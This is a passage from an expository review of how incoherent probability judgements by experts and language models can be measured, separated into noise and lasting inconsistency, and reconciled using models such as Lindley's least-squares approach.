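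These figures also suggest how much incoherence noise alone could produce. Suppose a doctor has a coherent underlying opinion, and the errors in the doctor's answers are independent, symmetrical around zero, and as large for "no heart failure" as for "heart failure". The error in the sum of those two answers then has the same distribution as the difference between two answers to one question. The sum would miss 100% by more than 10 points about 38% of the time, even with no stable inconsistency. A single total of 112% from such a doctor is therefore weak evidence about whether the doctor would give it again. If the doctors remembered some of their earlier answers, the true noise was larger than these figures show.

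Answers can also drift systematically, for example with practice. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments* (1993) reports an experiment designed to separate such changes from random ones. Participants were reliable with all three assessment methods, but their probabilities fell slightly over time as they became less overconfident. This drift is different from both noise and stable inconsistency, but two answers from one person aren't enough to tell it apart from noise.

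In a 1983 review of research on experts and non-experts, Wallsten and Budescu related the findings to the idea that subjective probabilities are vague. On that view, a doctor whose answers range from 30% to 45% may have no exact probability in mind from which those answers deviate.

### What the spread of answers reveals

*A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) showed that the size of the changes between repeated answers can help to test explanations of bias. If people judge a probability from a few remembered or imagined cases, different cases will come to mind each time. If the judgement is the proportion of N independent cases in which the event occurs, its variance is P(1 − P)/N, where P is the underlying probability. This is zero when P is 0 or 1 and highest when P is 0.5, so a graph of variance against the average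 judgement is an inverted U. The curve is higher when people use fewer cases. At P = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25 with four cases and 0.05 with a hundred.

Nobody can observe P, but the average of a person's repeated answers, M, can take its place in the formula. In the noise model, people misread cases before they count them. Misreading changes the chance that a case counts as a "yes", which moves M, but the variance is still M(1 − M)/N. In the Bayesian sampler, people count correctly and then pull the result towards 0.5. That squeezes the answers together, and the variance becomes:

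variance = [M(1 − M) − d(1 − d)] / N

Here d is the strength of the pull, as before. The table uses eight cases and d = 0.1.

| Underlying probability | Average judgement in both models | Standard deviation, noise model | Standard deviation, Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The difference is clearest in the top row, where the event has no remembered examples. Someone who misreads cases will sometimes count one by mistake, so their answers vary. The cautious sampler always finds none in eight cases and so answers 0.10 every time.

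Sundh and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to the variance as a function of M(1 − M). The slope is 1/N, which gives the number of mental cases. The intercept should be zero under the noise model and negative under the Bayesian sampler. Typing errors and misunderstandings add variance, so they make a negative intercept harder to detect. A rule such as weighted averaging predicts a slope near zero and a positive intercept if the same amount of random error is added to every answer.

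They applied this method to four experiments with 59, 84, 69 and 111 participants, mostly students at the University of Warwick. The first two were the weather experiments that had first tested the Bayesian sampler. The third used other kinds of weather, and the fourth asked about future events such as an early UK election. Participants answered 40 or 60 questions in random order, then answered the full set twice more, all within about 40 minutes.

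The slopes implied 2.7, 6.7, 3.1 and 6.4 mental cases, and the intercept was negative in every experiment. For questions with an average answer of 50%, the fitted curves imply a standard deviation between 17 and 26 percentage points, although the median across all questions was 10 points or less. An earlier method had estimated typical numbers of 10 and 48 cases in the first two experiments. In simulations with known answers, the old method overstated the number by about 20 on average and the new one by less than 1, which supports the new estimates.

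This is good evidence about groups but weaker evidence about individuals. Only 76 of the 323 participants had a significantly negative intercept of their own, which is roughly what one would expect from three answers per question. In simulations with a similar correction, the method detected the correction in half of the simulated people who used three cases and in about a tenth of those who used five.

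The inverted U has other possible causes. An error of constant size in log-odds produces a similar curve, since it moves probabilities near 0.5 the most. Sundh and colleagues found that it can also produce the negative intercept if its standard deviation is above about 0.8. Rounding could also lower the intercept, as a cautious correction would, because someone who rounds to the nearest 5% and answers "5%" three times has no variance at an average above zero. The test doesn't exclude misreading either, since people could misread some cases and still correct for having few of them.

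Averaging repeated answers won't remove the pull towards 0.5 (an estimated d = 0.076 in the first experiment), so judgements that start from a random sample can have stable inconsistencies.

### When one case leads to the next

The formulas above treat the cases that come to mind as independent, but a person who has just recalled one wet bank holiday will probably recall another. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, built a model in which each thought depends on the one before. ("Autocorrelated" means that successive items in a sequence resemble each other.)

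In the main example, 24 dots flash on a screen and a person judges the probability that there were more than 25. The person starts with one possible number, say 23, then considers another nearby, and is more likely to move to it if it fits what they saw. Over time they visit the more probable numbers more often, without working out the probability of each. Their judgement is the share of visited numbers above 25, with the same kind of correction as in the original Bayesian sampler.

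Because neighbouring thoughts are similar, ten of them carry less information than ten independent ones. The equivalent number of independent cases is:

effective number = N / (1 + 2 × the sum of the correlations)

The sum covers the correlations between cases one step apart, two steps apart and so on. If the first correlation is 0.7 and each one after it is 0.7 times the last, they sum to 2.33 and the divisor is 5.7. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the effective number of cases was about 17% of the number drawn. At that rate, the Warwick estimates of roughly three to seven independent cases would correspond to between 16 and 40 actual cases.

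Dependence between questions can instead hide both noise and incoherence from an analyst who asks related questions close together. If a person answers a repeated question by starting from the cases they used last time, the two answers will agree more closely than fresh ones would. In the extreme case, as Sundh and colleagues point out, someone who used the same cases for every question would give the same answer each time a question was repeated. Simple proportions counted from one set of cases would also be coherent, because each case either fits A or doesn't, so the proportions for A and not-A add up to 1.

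The autocorrelated sampler can explain many findings, including how long people take to decide and why their confidence intervals are too narrow. For probability judgements, though, it mostly makes the same predictions as a sampler that draws cases independently. The exceptions are effects of wording, such as the lower probabilities people give when a question names an untypical example. We therefore can't tell from the inverted U whether the cases people bring to mind depend on one another.

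### Asking a respondent that cannot remember

Researchers can ask a language model each question in a new conversation, so they can repeat a question without earlier answers influencing later ones.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) made an early comparison of language models with people. They questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, half weather and half political or social, and asked each question five times. On the sums and differences that Costello and Watts had tested on students in Dublin, the models' results resembled the students', close to zero when the additions and subtractions balanced and positive when they didn't. The variance of repeated answers formed an inverted U, and the larger models were more coherent and less variable.

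The resemblance is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem. Zhu and Griffiths note that a respondent who always answered 0.5 would show much the same pattern in the sums, and that their results don't distinguish the Bayesian sampler from the noise model. They also did not measure how much of each language model's incoherence would remain after repeated questioning.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did measure this, using the law of total probability. One item describes several news sources and their past accuracy, and asks for the probability that a textile plant will close. Separate questions ask how likely it is that one source, the Gazette, is careful or careless, and how likely the closure is in each case. The correct values are 0.258 for careful and 0.742 for careless, with closure probabilities of 0.114 and 0.374. They combine as follows:

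0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A coherent model's direct answer should equal the figure its other four answers imply, even if all five are wrong. Potash measured the discrepancy as the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the implied one. A direct answer of 0.40 against an implied 0.307 gives a discrepancy of 0.41.

To find out which discrepancies last, Potash put some items to each model in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The discrepancy r for item i in wording k has two parts:

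r(i, k) = μ(i) + e(i, k)

The lasting part, μ, is the same in all three wordings, and the noise, e, changes. The sizes of the two parts across all items are:

noise² = average variance of an item's three discrepancies

lasting part² = average of (an item's mean discrepancy)² − noise²/3

The subtraction is necessary because the mean of three noisy numbers is itself noisy. Without it, a model that is coherent on average but erratic would seem to have a lasting inconsistency. Suppose one item gives discrepancies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and another gives −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Both have a variance of 0.04, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The means are 0.3 and 0, and their squares average 0.045. Subtracting 0.04/3 leaves 0.032, and the square root gives a lasting part of 0.18.

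Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The average discrepancy below covers 90 items in the first wording, and the other columns cover 57 items that the models saw in all three wordings.

| Model | Average discrepancy | Lasting part (95% interval) | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
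| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

Gemini and GLM look equally incoherent in the first column, but Gemini's estimated lasting part is more than twice as large. If those estimates are right, averaging over several wordings would remove most of GLM's incoherence and much less of Gemini's. The intervals overlap, however, so the contrast is uncertain. DeepSeek was almost perfectly coherent on most items and consistently wrong on a few, which is why its lasting part exceeds its average discrepancy. (The lasting part is a root-mean-square, so large values count for more.)

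The lasting discrepancies mostly varied from item to item. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower, but both tendencies were small, so a fixed adjustment would not remove either model's discrepancies. Discrepancies were close to zero on simple items that stated every probability. They were largest when a claim had several linked parts and the evidence used words such as "usually". Longer reasoning made no clear difference. When Potash compared wordings of the same question, the wording that prompted more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent. Items with larger discrepancies had less accurate answers, partly because two answers that disagree can't both be right.

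Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, repeatedly asked identical questions of Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three mutually exclusive labels. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average. They estimated from the differences between repeated answers that a coherent system with the same random variation would be off by only 0.013, so noise can't account for most of Jev's incoherence. The probabilities of the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items.

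Li and colleagues also tested the language model Qwen3.8-27B. When they took the probability the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, the totals for a statement and its negation averaged 0.74. When they asked the model to write down a probability, the totals averaged 1.05. Whether the average fell below or above the coherent total of 1 thus depended on how the researchers obtained the probabilities.

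The two 2026 studies separate noise from stable inconsistency differently. Suppose a system always gives a higher answer to "How likely is it" than to "What is the probability". Potash's method counts that difference as noise, because it changes with the wording. Li and colleagues' design counts any effect of wording as stable, because repeating an identical question would never reveal it. They acknowledge this limitation and cite an audit in which rewording a question changed Jev's answers as much as negating it did. Distinguishing all the sources of variation would require several wordings and several repetitions of each.

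### Using the same method with people

Potash's equations would work equally well on an expert's answers if the expert answered the whole set of related questions each time. The study of general practitioners repeated single judgements, so it measured noise but could not show whether any incoherence lasted. In the Warwick experiments, students answered questions about events, their negations and their combinations three times. Sundh and colleagues used those answers to compare models of judgement, but the same data could show how much of each student's incoherence persisted.

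Memory is a bigger obstacle with people than with language models, where a researcher can be sure of removing its effect. The correction of noise²/3 assumes that the errors in the three rounds are independent. If an expert remembers the first answer, its error carries into the next two rounds, and the analyst then counts part of that error as lasting. Rewording the questions, asking unrelated ones in between and leaving longer gaps should all reduce the problem, but the analyst can't be sure that they remove it.

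The models' error rates don't transfer to people. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were within 1.5 percentage points of its implied ones on average, but a cardiologist's gap could be larger or smaller. The pattern of errors may not transfer either. The models' lasting discrepancies had no common direction, while people who misjudge conjunctions mostly err in the same direction. Some people's errors are stable, like those of the six students in the marble experiment who kept committing the conjunction fallacy.

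Repetition also takes the expert's time. Even the textile-plant check needs five answers, so three rounds need fifteen. A model of a real decision may involve dozens of such relations. An analyst who can ask only once has to assume how noisy the answers are instead of measuring it.

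## How can an expert's stated probabilities be treated as noisy measurements?

A surveyor who measures the angles of a triangular field as 62°, 59° and 56° knows that at least one reading is wrong, because they sum to 177° instead of 180°. If no reading is more doubtful than the others, the surveyor can add 1° to each. On average, the adjusted angles are more accurate than the original readings, because the adjustment combines them with the rule about triangles.

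Lindley and colleagues applied this procedure to probability judgements in a February 1978 technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, published as a journal article in 1979. Their model treats the expert as a measuring instrument and replaces the laws of geometry with the laws of probability. Because experts remember their earlier answers, the analyst usually has to assume a noise level rather than estimate it from repeated questions.

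### The investigator and the three distributions

Besides the stated probabilities q and the coherent underlying ones π, the model includes the events in question, A, such as rain tomorrow, and an investigator. The investigator is coherent and is uncertain about everything else in the model, including π. This can be an outside analyst or the expert thinking more carefully.

Three probability distributions describe the investigator's opinions:

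- p(A) is how likely the investigator thinks the events are before hearing from the expert.
- p(π given A) is the underlying probability that the investigator expects the expert to have if the event is going to happen, and if it isn't. A good weather forecaster should usually have a high probability of rain before wet days and a low one before dry days.
- p(q given π) describes the noise, meaning how far the stated number is likely to be from the underlying one.

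The model assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the event, so tomorrow's weather affects a forecaster's stated probability only through the forecaster's opinion. An expert can therefore err in two separate ways, by having a poor opinion or by stating a good one inaccurately.

In the internal approach, the investigator estimates the expert's underlying probabilities. Bayes' theorem gives:

p(π given q) ∝ p(q given π) × p(π)

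The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(π) is what the investigator, before hearing any answers, expected the expert to think. This approach suits experts who want to make their own judgements coherent.

In the external approach, the investigator uses the expert's answers to revise their own view of the event:

p(A given q) ∝ p(q given A) × p(A)

This approach treats the expert's numbers as evidence about the event, like a barometer reading. It suits a decision maker who has consulted an expert and needs a probability to act on.

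### One pair of answers, two results

Suppose an expert gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.3. In log-odds, these answers are 0.41 and −0.85. Taking the complement flips the sign, so the answer about not-A is a second reading for A, with log-odds of 0.85 (a probability of 0.70). If the two readings have independent errors of the same size, the best estimate is their average, which is log-odds of 0.63, or a probability of 0.65.

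Averaging two equally noisy readings halves the variance and so doubles the precision, which is one divided by the variance. If errors in log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.2, the answer of 0.6 alone would put π between 0.50 and 0.69, counting two standard deviations each way. The two answers together would put it between 0.59 and 0.71.

Averaging 0.6 and 0.7 directly would also have given 0.65, so using log-odds makes no difference to the estimate here. It matters more near 0 and 1, because errors can't push a probability past those limits.

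The external approach also requires an opinion about the event and about the expert's skill. In the worked example, the investigator initially gives A a probability of 0.5. They expect the expert's underlying log-odds to average +1 (a probability of 0.73) when A is true and −1 (0.27) when it is false, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The general formula for this set-up is:

log-odds of A = 2μ(q₁ − q₂) / (σ² + 2τ²)

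Here q₁ and q₂ are the two stated answers in log-odds, and μ is the average underlying log-odds when A is true. σ and τ are the standard deviations of the noise and of the expert's underlying log-odds, respectively. The result is log-odds of 2 × 1.26 / 2.04, or about 1.2, which is a probability of 0.77.

The two results differ because 0.65 estimates the expert's underlying probability, while 0.77 is the probability the investigator should hold after hearing the expert's stated probabilities. Under these assumptions, underlying log-odds of 0.63 are about 3.5 times as likely when A is true as when it is false, so the investigator believes the expert is underconfident and corrects for it. If μ were 0.5 instead of 1, the external result would also be 0.65, because the investigator would then regard the expert's underlying probabilities as calibrated and would adopt them if they were known.

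Lindley and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a meteorologist always gives rain a probability of 0.6 before wet days and 0.4 before dry ones. The meteorologist is badly underconfident, but anyone who knows this pattern can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6 and of a dry day on hearing 0.4.

The external result is therefore only as accurate as the investigator's opinion of the expert. In the example, raising μ to 2 would change the answer from 0.77 to 0.92. A weather service could estimate μ from years of forecasts, but an analyst who asks about an event that has never happened usually has no such record. Most of the practical methods use the internal approach because it hardly depends on the expert's skill if the noise is small compared with the range of opinions the expert might have had.

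### Finding the nearest coherent answers

The internal approach becomes much simpler with two further assumptions. One is that each stated answer equals the underlying value plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ². The probability of getting a particular set of answers is then proportional to:

exp[−Σ(qᵢ − πᵢ)² / 2σ²]

The other assumption is that the investigator had no strong expectations about π, so that p(π) is roughly flat. The most probable underlying values are then those that make this expression as large as possible, which means making the sum of squared adjustments, Σ(qᵢ − πᵢ)², as small as possible. Only coherent values are allowed, so the investigator is looking for the coherent set closest to the stated one. This is the method of least squares, which surveyors also use. (For unconditional probabilities, moving to the nearest coherent set also comes with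 a guarantee about accuracy.)

If the events exclude one another and cover every possibility, the adjusted values must sum to 1. The sum of squares is smallest when every answer moves by the same amount:

πᵢ = qᵢ + (1 − Σq)/n

Lindley and colleagues asked someone how likely their own death was to fall into each of five categories. The answers summed to 0.83, so this formula adds 0.17/5 = 0.034 to each.

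| Cause of death | Stated | Equal errors in probability | Equal errors in log-odds | Divided by 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.310 | 0.301 |
| Heart disease | 0.20 | 0.234 | 0.244 | 0.241 |
| Stroke | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| Other natural causes | 0.20 | 0.234 | 0.244 | 0.241 |
| Unnatural causes | 0.08 | 0.114 | 0.089 | 0.096 |

All three corrected columns sum to 1, apart from rounding, but they assume different things about the errors. In general, each answer should move in proportion to the variance of its error. If the errors are equal in log-odds, answers near 0.5 are the least certain in absolute terms, so cancer gets 0.06 of the missing 0.17 and unnatural causes only 0.01. The last column divides every answer by the total, which is probably the repair most people would try first. This is equivalent to assuming that the variance of each error is proportional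 to the stated probability.

Moving every answer by the same amount can also produce impossible probabilities. If five probabilities sum to 1.37, each has to fall by 0.074 to bring the total to 1, and a stated 0.05 becomes −0.024. An analyst who expects small probabilities should use log-odds or set a separate variance for each answer.

One way to set the variances is to ask the expert for a range around each answer and treat its width as proportional to the standard deviation. If one answer's range is twice as wide as another's, the first answer takes four times as much of the correction. Savage wrote that people with inconsistent opinions give up the ones they are unsure of to keep the ones they are sure of, but he complained that nothing in the theory made "sure" and "unsure" exact. The variances give these words an exact meaning, so they can represent the fact that most people would be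 sure of a 0.5 probability that a coin lands heads, but much less sure of any probability that a drawing pin lands on its head.

Requiring an expert's probabilities to sum to 1 adds little information when the list is long. With n items on the list, it increases the precision of each answer by a factor of n/(n − 1). Precision doubles for an event and its complement, but rises by only 25% for five causes of death.

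### The two rainy days

The rain forecaster's answers give two estimates of the probability of rain on both days. The direct answer is 0.20, and the product of 0.4 and 0.8 is 0.32. Least squares combines them, giving more weight to the more precise one.

Suppose all three answers have independent errors with variance σ². If the 0.4 is wrong by a small amount, the product is wrong by 0.8 times as much, and an error in the 0.8 changes the product by 0.4 times as much. The variance of the product is then approximately:

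(0.8² + 0.4²) × σ² = 0.80σ²

The product is slightly more precise than the direct answer, even though it combines two errors, because multiplying by numbers below 1 shrinks them. Its weight is 1/0.80 = 1.25, compared with 1 for the direct answer:

(1 × 0.20 + 1.25 × 0.32) / 2.25 = 0.27

The precision is 2.25 times that of the direct answer. This is an approximation because the product rule is not linear, but minimising the sum of the squared adjustments to all three numbers gives almost the same result, with about 0.35 for day 1, 0.78 for day 2 if day 1 is wet, and 0.27 for both. That sum is 0.008, compared with 0.014 if only the 0.2 is changed, to 0.32, and 0.09 if only the 0.8 is changed, to 0.5.

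The result depends somewhat on the scale on which the errors are assumed to be equal. If they are equal in log-odds instead, the direct answer of 0.2 is more precise than the 0.4 that goes into the product, and the combined estimate is 0.25. The forecaster's three answers don't show which scale is right, so reporting the result as 0.267 would be a mistake.

### How much extra questions help

An analyst can use the same method deliberately, by asking about events that don't matter in themselves to get a better estimate of one that does. Lindley and colleagues call this extending the conversation. In their example, someone gives a probability of 0.7 that the United States will have a major energy crisis within ten years. The same person gives the crisis a probability of 0.5 if effective new methods of using solar energy appear during that time and 0.8 if they don't, and gives a probability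 of 0.5 that such methods will appear.

The answers about solar energy imply a probability of 0.65 for the crisis. If the 0.5 for the new methods is exact, this implied figure is the average of two answers with independent errors, so it has half the variance of the direct answer and gets twice the weight:

(0.70 + 2 × 0.65) / 3 = 0.67

The estimate has barely changed, but it is three times as precise as the direct answer. If the probability of the new methods is a judgement with its own error, this falls slightly, to 2.7 times. The loss depends on the gap between 0.5 and 0.8. If the crisis were equally likely with and without the new methods, an error in the probability of the new methods would not affect the estimate.

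With n equally likely conditions instead of two, the estimate would be n + 1 times as precise as the direct answer, or 11 times as precise with ten conditions. An expert probably could not improve an estimate that much without learning anything new.

The weak point is the assumption of independent errors. Someone who judges the chance of an energy crisis three times will probably think about the same oil reserves and the same politics each time, and whatever they overlook will affect all three answers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is still 0.67, but its precision rises by a factor of only 1.5 instead of 3. At that correlation, ten equally likely conditions raise the precision by a factor of only 1.8, and adding more conditions can never raise it by more than a factor of 2.

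In the rain example, the same correlation would change the estimate for both days only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it would cut the gain in precision from 2.25 times to about 1.2 times. In these examples, an analyst who ignores correlation gets a reasonable estimate but is far too confident in it. Robert Winkler also found, when he modelled how to combine probability distributions from several experts or other sources, that the combined distribution was highly sensitive to the dependence between sources.

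Correlations are hard to estimate. Lindley and colleagues suggest asking the expert for a range around one answer, then asking them to give the range again supposing that a related answer is exactly right. The more the range narrows, the higher the correlation. They admit that this may be too demanding and propose asking only for upper and lower limits on the correlation, which give limits on the precision. The sampling models of judgement offer some reason to assume that the correlation is high, since a person who has just recalled cases for one question may well reuse them for the next.

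### The investigator's own judgements

One objection is that the investigator is also a person, so if experts are incoherent, the investigator's three distributions probably will be too. Correcting them would require another investigator, whose distributions would also need correcting, and so on. If a coherent investigator were available, the expert could have consulted them before answering.

Lindley and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the regress has to stop somewhere, because the adjusted answers can't be coherent unless the person adjusting them is. They think it reasonable to suppose that a fallible person, given time and perhaps a pencil and paper, can find and repair their own inconsistencies. The work is also useful for more than one problem, because once an investigator has settled on the distributions, they can apply them to the expert's later judgements.

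Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, considered whether the regress might be harmless. If each higher level of judgement influences the final answer less than the one below, then after a few levels it would hardly matter how anyone resolved the remaining inconsistencies. They could not show that the influence shrinks in this way and left it as an open problem.

The internal approach is fairly insensitive to the noise the investigator assumes. With independent errors and a flat p(π), answers of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for not-A always give an estimate between 0.60 and 0.70, whatever noise is assigned to each. Doubling the standard deviation for the answer about not-A only lowers the estimate from 0.65 to 0.62. The external approach depends much more on the investigator's assumptions, since reasonable people could easily disagree about an expert's skill by enough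 to move the result from 0.65 to 0.92.

Specifying the distributions may be a bigger practical problem. The 1978 report calls this the major obstacle to using the model and says nobody had shown that experts or laypeople could do it for a non-trivial problem. The least familiar part is p(π given A), which requires the investigator to say what a doctor would think about a patient who has appendicitis and about one whose stomach pain has some other cause.

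The statistician Simon French pointed out that if the investigator and the expert have usually agreed in the past, an investigator who thinks rain is likely will expect the expert to think so too. In that case, p(π given A) should depend on p(A). Lindley and colleagues answered that their model already implies some agreement, because a good expert's opinions follow the weather the investigator is trying to predict. They added that information known to both people might explain any further agreement.

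Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, also identified a mathematical difficulty. Lindley and colleagues had proposed the average of the possible values of π as the adjusted answer, but when the product rule is involved, an average of coherent sets can be incoherent. For the two rainy days, the sets 0.2, 0.5, 0.10 and 0.6, 0.9, 0.54 are both coherent because the third number in each is the product of the first two. Their average, 0.4, 0.7, 0.32, is incoherent because 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Choosing the single most probable set avoids this problem, but that set may be hard to compute.

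Nau instead searches through distributions over the basic outcomes, all of which are coherent. For each of the expert's answers, the method calculates the expected gain or loss on a bet that uses the answer as its price. Linear programming then finds the distribution that makes the largest of these amounts as small as possible.

Nau tried the method on the seven judgements that one of the three authors had made about how another would die. The unconditional probabilities of 0.33, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.12 became 0.343, 0.282, 0.243 and 0.133, and those conditional on a natural death changed from 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28 to 0.395, 0.325 and 0.280. Heart failure is now about 1.22 times as likely as cancer in both lists. For a simple list of exclusive outcomes, the method gives the same answers as least squares with suitable weights. In harder cases it is easier to compute than least squares, but the weights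 no longer represent error variances, so the result has no measure of precision.

### Errors in one direction

The basic model assumes that the expert's errors average zero. Lindley and colleagues mention that the model could allow for bias, but their worked examples don't include any. This is a serious gap because much of the incoherence in studies of human judgement has a consistent direction.

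Take the pull towards 0.5 that both the noise model and the Bayesian sampler predict. In the earlier example with d = 0.1, it raised the total for three outcomes to 1.10. Least squares subtracts 0.033 from each answer:

| Underlying | Average stated | After least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.467 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.307 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.227 |

The adjusted probabilities are closer to the underlying ones overall, but the adjustment made the one correct answer wrong and removed only about half of the largest error. With just two outcomes, the adjustment would change nothing on average, because the pull leaves their average total at 1.

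An analyst who knew the direction and size of the bias could subtract it before reconciling the answers. If d were 0.1, subtracting 0.1 from each answer and dividing by 0.8 would recover the underlying values exactly. But estimates of d vary widely between tasks, and an analyst can't tell from one round of answers how much of a discrepancy is bias. For example, Lindley and colleagues suggest that the person whose probabilities for causes of death summed to 0.83 may have given low answers because the subject was unpleasant. If so, the errors were not independent noise, and adding 0.034 to each of the five answers is right only if the discomfort lowered them all by the same amount.

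### Conflicts too large to be noise

Brown and Lindley trace their work on incoherence to a problem faced by an official at the US Federal Energy Administration, who had to give Congress probabilistic estimates of energy demand for particular uses, such as lighting schools in the Northwest. Analysts could estimate that demand from the number of students and light bulbs, from an older study plus an allowance for growth, or from a survey of schools in Washington, D.C. There were up to a dozen such methods, and their results sometimes differed by a factor of three or more, even when each looked reliable by itself.

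Brown and Lindley illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical case in which one method gives an estimate of 2 billion kilowatt-hours, give or take 20%, and another gives 4 billion, give or take 40%. The 95% ranges are 1.6 to 2.4 and 2.4 to 5.6, so they just touch. The usual formula weights each estimate by its precision and adds the precisions together. This gives about 2.1 billion, with a range of 1.7 to 2.5, which is narrower than either original range. Most people would become less confident on learning that two good methods disagreed so badly, but the formula always narrows the range. Brown and Lindley complain that it ignores how far apart the estimates are.

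Least squares has the same fault when the analyst fixes the size of the noise in advance. If an expert gave A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.05, the estimate for A would be 0.84, with the same precision as the 0.65 calculated from 0.6 and 0.3.

An analyst can check whether noise plausibly explains a conflict between answers by comparing its size with the assumed error. If each answer has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, the difference between two readings of the same probability should have a standard deviation of about 0.28. Answers of 0.6 for an event and 0.3 for its complement imply readings that differ by 0.44, which could easily happen by chance. Answers of 0.6 and 0.05 imply a difference of 2.5, nine times the standard deviation. An analyst who finds a conflict that large should conclude that the expert misread a question or that the assumed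 noise is much too low, and should not average the answers.

Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, changed the model to deal with a related problem, in which several people each state a mean and a standard deviation for an uncertain quantity. He recommends replacing the normal distributions behind least squares with t-distributions, which give more probability to large errors. When one opinion is far from several others that agree, it can then have little effect on the combined estimate, whereas under a normal distribution it would still shift the average. This doesn't help much with only two opinions, since either could be the mistake, but the combined distribution can at least be wide or have two peaks instead of being concentrated around a value that neither person believes.

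### Do underlying probabilities exist?

The internal approach assumes that there is a π to estimate. Brown and Lindley ask whether everything an expert might say has one best reconciliation, and they offer a thought experiment in favour. A newborn child starts with some set of probabilities and revises them by Bayes' theorem in response to everything they see and hear. After decades of experience, the starting point would hardly matter, so the adult could rationally hold only one set of opinions.

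Brown and Lindley themselves concluded that a unique reconciliation of incoherent judgements seemed unlikely, given what was then known. In a note, they point out that many people who interpret probability as personal belief think two coherent observers can see the same evidence and still disagree. Others think that evidence fixes a unique probability, but nobody had found a general way to calculate it, despite considerable effort.

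Another problem is that the thought experiment defines π, at best, as what an ideal reasoner with the expert's experience would believe. In the noise model, π has to be the value around which the expert's actual answers vary. If a forecaster's answers always clustered around 0.20, that would be their centre even if an ideal reasoner would say 0.32. Repeated questioning has found cases of this kind, in which people or language models are inconsistent in the same way each time. Their answers don't centre on any coherent set of values, so errors that average zero can't explain the incoherence.

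Brown and Lindley also considered defining π as the result of reconciling more and more of the expert's answers, but worried that this is circular, because the method of reconciliation already refers to π. Another of their proposals avoids π by using the stability of each answer, meaning how far it would probably move if the expert thought for longer. A probability of 0.5 for heads would not move at all, while 0.5 for Oxford to win the Boat Race against Cambridge might. Less stable answers would then be adjusted more. This is close to what sensible people do informally, but it has a similar problem, because thinking for longer includes noticing and removing inconsistencies, which the proposal was supposed to explain how to do. They also accepted that the best adjustment might depend on which probability the decision maker cares about, in which case no single set of adjusted probabilities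 would be best for every purpose.

Even if there is no true π, least squares still makes sense as a way to reach coherence with the smallest total change, so 0.27 remains a reasonable compromise between 0.20 and 0.32. But the analyst can no longer claim that the estimate is 2.25 times as precise, because there is no true value for it to be close to. The external approach doesn't need π. Lindley and colleagues point out that the investigator can judge p(q given A) directly, by finding out what numbers this expert tends to state when such events happen and when they don't.

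Freeling (1981), in *Alternate Theories of Belief and the Implications for Incoherence, Reconciliation, and Sensitivity*, looked back on several years of this research, including his own. He reported some success in developing techniques, but wrote that "there is no unique reconciliation of a set of inconsistent values". Every method needed further information from the expert, such as how precise each answer was or how confident they were in it. Freeling took this as a sign that single numbers don't capture everything a person believes.

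He therefore examined theories that describe a belief by an upper and a lower probability instead of one value, but did not recommend replacing ordinary probability with any of them. He argued that the rules of probability describe how a perfect reasoner would think, but an adviser has to help people who reason imperfectly. So he emphasised sensitivity analysis, which means repeating a calculation with different inputs to see whether the decision changes. For example, a builder might postpone a job only if the probability of rain on both days is above 0.5. Every figure between 0.20 and 0.32 then leads to the same choice, so the forecaster's incoherence doesn't matter. If the threshold is 0.25, the choice depends on how the analyst resolves the conflict, and it would be worth consulting the forecaster again.

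## How can uncertain and conflicting probabilities be carried through a larger model?

A decision often depends on a probability that no expert stated. An engineer may have judged how likely a pump is to fail and how likely a shutdown is after a failure, but the manager wants to know the probability of a shutdown from any cause. An analyst could make the stated probabilities coherent and then calculate from them, but the result would be a single figure with no indication of its uncertainty.

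Gerhard Paaß's 1990 paper, reissued online in 2013, presents a method that keeps the uncertainty in experts' probabilities. He cites Hogarth's findings to explain why he doesn't treat experts' numbers as exact, and he takes from the 1979 measurement model the idea that a stated probability is a noisy reading. He extends that idea to whole networks of propositions, including those with circular rules.

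### Possible worlds

The method starts from a list of basic propositions. A possible world assigns true or false to every proposition on the list. The two propositions about rain, one for each day, give four worlds, from wet-wet to dry-dry, and k propositions give 2ᵏ.

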